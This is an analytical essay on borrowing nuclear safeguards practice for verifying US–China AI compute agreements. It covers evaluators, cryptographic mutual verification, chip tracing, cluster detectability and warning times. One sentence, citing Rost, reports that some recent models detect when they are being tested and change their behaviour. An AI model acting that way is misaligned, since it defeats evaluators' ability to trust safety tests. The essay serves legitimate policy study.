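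An agency that allotted inspector-days in proportion to declared chips would reward states for underreporting, even though computing capacity looks like the fairest basis for dividing up inspections. A state that declared 300,000 accelerators and hid 100,000 would get a quarter fewer inspector-days than if it had declared them all. The agency should instead use an outside estimate of the total supply, which again raises the question of where that estimate comes from.

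### Where the intelligence would come from

Much of the outside evidence about China would come from the United States and its partners, where most of the companies with records of chip production and sales are based. American agencies also have unusually good satellites and long experience of intercepting communications. Much of the evidence about the United States would be public, such as company announcements and building permits. China's intelligence services would add to it, but Beijing might not want to reveal what they know.

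A common evaluator would therefore have a file on the United States that anyone could check and a file on China containing a lot of secret American intelligence. China could repeat Berdennikov's objections almost word for word. Ignoring foreign intelligence would not solve the problem, because such intelligence first exposed many of the hidden nuclear programmes.

Three rules would help. The agency could publish how many tips it received about each state, without naming the sources. An auditor approved by both governments could compare the tips that staff pursued with those they dropped. And each government could submit a fixed number of questions a year, perhaps 20, that the agency must put to the other without judging the evidence behind them. Neither government would then have to trust the agency's selection, and the limit would prevent them from flooding each other with accusations.

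### A common evaluator, separate judges or mutual checks

The nuclear record gives little reason to think that the United States and China would accept a common evaluator. Both have voluntary agreements that cover only nuclear material in facilities the state offers and the IAEA selects. Each year the agency concludes that this material stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreement allows, but it draws no conclusion about either country as a whole. The two countries would be the main subjects of inspection under an AI agreement. The November 2025 draft treaty, which would give both of them inspectors and a say over the rules, is a more realistic model than a copy of the IAEA, but neither government would likely approve a finding against itself.

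Rival states have shared a secretariat before. Since 1991 a joint agency of Argentina and Brazil has sent each country's inspectors to the other's nuclear plants, with the IAEA inspecting as well. But both governments had by then decided that they did not want nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both want the best AI.

The alternative with the longest history between great powers is for each government to judge for itself. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, the two sides exchanged data and could each make up to 18 inspections a year. Each judged the other's compliance using this information and its own satellites. Neither had to reveal its secrets to a common body, but no common body could settle their disputes. In January 2023 the United States accused Russia of refusing inspections, and the next month Russia suspended its participation.

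National verification would also reveal less about AI than about missiles. In 2025 Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that governments could learn the broad shape of a rival's computing and power investments on their own, but not reliably what its chips were calculating. The group, many of them at Oxford University, proposes a form of mutual verification in which neither side has to show the other its data:

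1. Engineers from both countries inspect the hardware in a declared data centre and then monitor it for tampering.
2. As the chips work, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments. These are short strings of characters computed from the data, which do not reveal the data but would no longer match if anyone altered it.
3. The owner later takes the records to a neutral data centre that both countries helped to build and guard. Computers there check that the records match the strings.
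4. The other country's tests run on the records, for example to add up the operations in a training run and compare the total with the limit. The owner does not see the content of the tests, and the other country does not see the records.
5. Only the result comes out, and the computers delete the rest.

Some AI chips already have features that could produce the commitments, and engineers could build separate devices for network equipment. Harack and colleagues think the whole system could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort. The neutral data centre is the most doubtful part because it would hold both countries' secrets, and there is no publicly known way to secure it against a determined state. Ideally, a third country would host it, and each side might keep the right to wipe the machines.

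Automatic tests would leave less for an evaluator to decide. An official's opinion of a country would not affect the arithmetic that shows whether a run exceeded 10²⁷ operations. People would still have to judge some questions, such as whether a model was dangerous in a way that no test covered. For the most sensitive cases, Harack and colleagues imagine assessors who see the secret material and then accept a ban on working for AI companies, or spend years living at an isolated site.

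This scheme checks correctness far better than completeness. It can show what happened on the chips it covers, but it cannot check a data centre that no one declared. For undeclared sites, Harack and colleagues rely on satellites and intelligence, with each government checking the other's declarations. The two countries could then have very little need for a common evaluator, and would still disagree about the hidden sites that worry them most.

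Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution is desirable, but they say that institutions are especially valuable when three or more states have complicated arrangements. They also describe peer review, in which teams of national experts examine other countries' compliance, as Financial Action Task Force members do for rules against money laundering. Peer review might suit the many states with small AI industries. Governments under inspection tend to prefer such indirect methods, which protect their secrets, while governments that want reassurance prefer to look for themselves.

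The most likely agreement between Washington and Beijing is a modest joint secretariat that keeps the chip registers, runs the neutral data centre and records whether each side answered questions on time. It would publish those facts and leave governments to draw their own conclusions. Other countries would lose most from this arrangement, because few have the satellites or spies to form their own view. If the two powers disagreed about a suspicious building, these countries would have to choose between the American conclusion and the Chinese one.

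## Arguments for and against carrying nuclear practices over to AI

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, suggested that AI might need an agency like the IAEA. Many specialists replied that the comparison was poor. Much of their criticism concerns the agency as a whole, including its members, its legal powers and the politics that created it. A government could accept this criticism and still want to borrow one of the IAEA's methods, such as checking scientific papers against countries' declarations.

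### The case for borrowing

The argument for using these methods on AI has four premises:

1. A secret programme leaves traces that it does not control, such as sellers' invoices, an electricity company's meter records or waste heat.
2. Analysts can tell these traces from those of lawful work.
3. They can compare the traces with a declaration that the state had a duty to make.
4. If the two don't match, somebody can follow up with questions and a visit.

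If all four hold, a government planning a secret training run takes a real risk, even though nobody can search its whole territory.

There is good evidence that large AI clusters leave traces. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that AI and nuclear technology both need finite physical inputs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that AI's supply chain is narrower. Many of its steps depend on one to three companies, while each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 makers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s,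 they would be enough for 25 clusters of 39,000 chips each.

Distinguishing these traces from those of lawful work is harder. A particle of highly enriched uranium in a farm-machinery workshop has few innocent explanations, but a building that draws 10 megawatts day and night has many. Koopmanschap and Barten mention smelters, paper mills, hospitals and 137 American cryptocurrency mines. Cooling equipment is more distinctive. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers beside a building that small would be unusual. A duty to declare every large cluster also helps, because analysts then only need to recognise a cluster, not work out what it computes.

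The other two premises depend on governments, which have not yet agreed to declare their clusters or admit inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that an AI agency would depend on its members' consent, as the IAEA does.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts have a 63% chance of finding and recognising a secret cluster's traces in chip sales, that the declaration is detailed enough to reveal the mismatch 90% of the time, and that inspectors get a useful visit 60% of the time. The chance of exposure is then 0.63 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 34%. Three independent sources as good as the sales records would raise the first figure to 95% and the chance of exposure to 51%. No number of sources could raise it above 54%, the product of the other two figures. Once analysts have a few good sources, better access would help more than another database.

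### What Krawec's ratings measure

Krawec's study is the closest existing attempt to work out which practices would transfer. She listed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for AI counterparts in model development and computing hardware. For each tool, she asked how complex it would be to build, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would be willing and able to run it, and whether it could start within a year or would take many years. She discussed three of the tools in detail.

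| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | A public database of papers, company announcements, patents and news | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
| Voluntary reporting scheme | Developers publish more about incidents, outside audits and safety tests | Medium | Companies already publish some of this, but each decides how much |
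| Physical inventory listing, an itemised report of a facility's nuclear material | A confidential list of the chips, servers, memory, network and cooling equipment in each data centre | Low | It needs an authority that can compel companies to report |

Krawec based the ratings on reasoning about each tool, not on trials. The deciding factor in all three is whose consent the tool needs. The ratings therefore show how soon someone could start using a tool, not how likely it is to expose a secret programme.

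That second standard might nearly reverse the order. A public database would contain little about a laboratory that publishes nothing, and no developer would voluntarily report a run it was hiding. The hardware inventory is the hardest to obtain, but it would supply the declaration on which the argument for transfer depends. Krawec expects the database to have gaps and recommends combining open sources, voluntary disclosures and outside measurements, as the IAEA does.

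*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research, and finds that the IAEA's monitoring of scientific literature "can cleanly adapt" to public AI research. Scher expects this to work against people who break the rules openly, perhaps out of conviction. Covert projects would be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips.

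### No equivalent of plutonium

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that IAEA-style verification would fail because inspectors can detect tiny traces of the special materials a nuclear weapon requires, whereas AI is software with uses everywhere. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but smugglers already move them in bulk and Chinese companies may learn to make comparable ones.

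Belfield replies that only the finished model is intangible. Training it takes very expensive equipment and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could monitor the run much as they monitor enrichment in a centrifuge plant. The comparison is good during the run but poor afterwards, because training doesn't leave behind anything like the uranium dust that inspectors can sample to detect past enrichment.

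The cartel argument also matters more for an export ban than for verification. Inspectors can count things that anyone may legally own, as the IAEA does at legal enrichment plants. If Chinese companies made all their own chips, an American export ban would fail, but an inspector with access to their factories could still compare the output with China's declaration.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, raises a different difficulty, which is that IAEA inspectors measure physical things, and an AI model's abilities have no such measure. Some recent models even detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. This is a strong objection to an agency that certifies models as safe, but a weaker one to an agency that counts chips. Chips are further removed from the danger than plutonium is, however, because 39,000 chips may be answering customers' questions,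 whereas eight kilograms of separated plutonium is most of what a bomb requires.

Horowitz and Kahn also observe that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This makes AI less like a nuclear weapon, but it could make verification easier, because a training run slightly above the limit would give only a slight advantage, and missing it would be far less serious than missing a bomb. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence, if anyone built it, might give its owner a lasting lead. In that case, a missed run could matter as much as a missed bomb.

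### Cheaper training

Horowitz and Kahn add that better algorithms keep reducing the need for chips. Belfield concedes much of this. He writes that large algorithmic gains, or advances in spreading training over many sites, would weaken the case for his proposed agency.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks to find out which would fail first: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. The first two become more expensive as the compute needed for a violation falls, but remain possible because inspectors know where the chips are or can follow them from the factory. The search for hidden chips eventually fails because buildings that house small clusters look like ordinary buildings.

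The table combines their description of each size with the earlier example, in which 39,000 H100s complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The last column assumes that the compute needed for the same ability falls threefold each year.

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside | When it could match that run in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | After 15 months |
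| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | After 3.3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | After 5.4 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that clusters remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. That figure rests on one experiment with satellite images, in which a program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. If a government is hiding its cluster, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

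The largest training runs are also growing, which is part of the answer. Belfield cites a forecast that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations will be possible by 2030, using about 5 gigawatts. If developers keep scaling up like that, a rule about the largest runs will still apply to very conspicuous sites. But a rule meant to keep one particular ability out of reach has only a year or two before the cluster needed to develop it becomes hard to detect.

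That answer would not apply under a treaty that stopped the frontier from growing, so such a treaty would have to restrict research as well. Scher cites a finding that about half the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s to develop. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a larger one, so researchers would still need bigger clusters to test them. Scher also expects criminal penalties to cut such research to between 1 and 10% of its former level, but calls this estimate speculative. These measures could slow the fall in the compute that training requires but probably not stop it, so they weaken the objection from cheaper training without removing it.

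### Copied models and private companies

Inspectors cannot monitor a model that anyone can download. Afina and Lewis think the growth of open-source AI makes containment difficult or impossible, and Horowitz and Kahn note that companies often profit from spreading their models widely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that the size of frontier models, which can reach terabytes, may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect, but this helps little because a fast link can move a terabyte in just over a minute.

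AI models can be copied, which defeats a plan to keep finished models from spreading. Nuclear safeguards have a similar gap, since inspectors can count plutonium but cannot recall the centrifuge designs that Khan's network put on disks. Copying is much less of a problem for detecting secret training, because a copied model already exists somewhere and its developer may have declared it. But a state can train a copied model further at a small fraction of the original cost, and that run might be too small to find.

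Private companies lead AI development, while governments dominated early nuclear work. This is one of the main objections to applying nuclear practices to AI in an article by Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation specialist, which Digital Watch summarises in *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* National laws could address the legal side by requiring AI companies to report, as they do for nuclear companies. Belfield expects only five to ten very large companies to matter at the frontier, so there would be few to supervise.

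The political problems are more difficult. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that industry could capture an international AI body. Such a body would need engineers who understand training clusters, and most such engineers work for the companies it would inspect. The companies would also know far more about their own systems than any government reporting on them.

### Leading states and voluntary safeguards

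The nuclear precedent is weakest for the states that matter most in AI. The United States, China and the other three nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards only by voluntary offer, at facilities the IAEA selects from lists the states provide. According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, when staff analyse how one of these states could divert material, they consider the possibility that it withdraws material from safeguards without telling the agency.

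An AI agreement on the same terms would let the United States offer 60 data centres for inspection, of which inspectors might visit five. They could report that those five were as described, but they could not report on the other 55 or on any data centre not on the list.

Belfield proposes to back an international agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states that accept the agency's checks could import the most advanced chips. This would give Brazil or Indonesia an incentive to accept the checks, but a much weaker one to the United States, whose companies design the chips, or to China if it can make enough of its own. The plan would reproduce the nuclear arrangement, in which the leading powers supervise everyone else.

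It would also be hard to persuade other countries to accept a rule that favoured the current leader. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one of the works attributes this to a belief that the plan would make American dominance permanent. The NPT came only after both superpowers could destroy each other and wanted fewer rivals. China might see an AI limit that preserved an American lead much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

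The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a better legal precedent because it puts the same duties on every member, including the United States, Russia and China. Its challenge inspections can begin at 12 hours' notice. But its enforcement record is poor. Wasil (2024) recounts in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the convention's inspectorate found Syria in violation in 2021 and suspended some of the country's privileges, but Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russia itself had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and no official investigation followed.

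Wasil still considers verification valuable because it gives governments information they can trust. He thinks an AI agreement would need to last only long enough for researchers to learn to build advanced AI safely, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years.

### Whether a warning would come in time

The IAEA bases its goals for how quickly to detect missing material on estimates of how long a state would need to turn it into metal parts for a weapon if everything else were ready. These estimates are seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds, one to three months for irradiated fuel and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The goals of one month, three months and one year are close to the upper ends of the last three ranges. The one-month goal also covers plutonium metal, so even in the nuclear case the agency might not detect missing material until the state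 had finished the parts.

For AI, the equivalent is the time from the start of a forbidden training run to a finished model. Belfield wrote in 2024 that frontier runs take months and that the few companies capable of them do one or two a year. By 2026 developers were releasing new flagship versions every few months, though not every new version requires training from scratch. The table assumes a 90-day run and a new generation every six months.

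| Interval between checks | Worst case when inspectors arrive | Chance that a check falls during the run |
|---|---|---|
| One month | The run is a third finished | 100% |
| Three months | The run has just finished | 99% |
| One year | The run ended nine months ago, and a newer generation is out | 25% |

Only a one-month interval between checks leaves time to act before a training run ends. Even then, a 60-day wait for a reply, which the Additional Protocol allows for questions about imports, would last until the end of the run. An AI agency would need to check monthly and get answers within days.

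Even monthly checks would be too infrequent for the largest clusters. The Abilene site, with the equivalent of about a million H100s, could in principle do a run of 10²⁶ operations in three and a half days. Only continuous monitoring is fast enough to catch such a run, and it is one of the easier IAEA practices to borrow. Scher and colleagues note that the agency receives encrypted data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors around the world.

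Inspectors would have more time to detect a secret training run on a hidden cluster than on a declared one. The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines detection time as the time available for noticing a step on the way to a weapon, and the steps towards a secret run include buying the chips and constructing the building. If those steps took a year and the training took three months, inspectors would have 15 months. Yearly analysis of trade records and satellite images could be quick enough to detect a hidden cluster, but it would be far too slow to detect misuse of a declared one.

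Reaching a first broader conclusion, the IAEA's slowest procedure, would transfer worst to AI because it usually takes four to ten years. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would fall at least 81-fold in that time.

### Copying the agency and copying its methods

Stewart argues in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023) that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and know what it is. Hiroshima settled both points for nuclear weapons. Afina and Lewis wrote the same year that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. Belfield replied that governments already agreed to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing the models would produce better evidence.

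Official opinion has since moved towards Belfield, but willingness to act has not kept pace. In July 2026 the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, urged governments to agree on rules without waiting for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima, according to The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*. Chatham House (2026) blames the failure of international AI governance on a political economy that makes coordination close to impossible, rather than on a lack of foresight. It advises states and companies to prepare for a crisis and plan how to use the aftermath.

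These are objections to founding an agency, and the voluntary status of safeguards in the leading states and the weakness of enforcement are mostly objections to that too. They are much weaker objections to individual practices. Researchers can collect papers and tenders without a treaty, and one government can buy satellite images of another's data centres without its permission. Hatz finds that many authors use the nuclear case without proposing to copy its institutions, with some borrowing its concepts and others studying its failures.

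Unlike the institutional problems, cheaper training and copied models would weaken the methods no matter who used them. A satellite image of a 1-megawatt building is equally uninformative to an international agency, an American intelligence analyst and a graduate student. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" often combine the two kinds of objection, so the institutional problems can make the methods look worse than they are. But a method will not necessarily work just because it needs no treaty.

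The critics' alternatives also address problems other than secret AI development. Afina and Lewis prefer a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research, and rules like those of the US Food and Drug Administration. Horowitz and Kahn favour standards organisations such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Such bodies could do a great deal to make AI products safer and spread good practice, but none of them searches for work that a government is hiding. A state that feared a rival's secret training run would still need some way to look for it.
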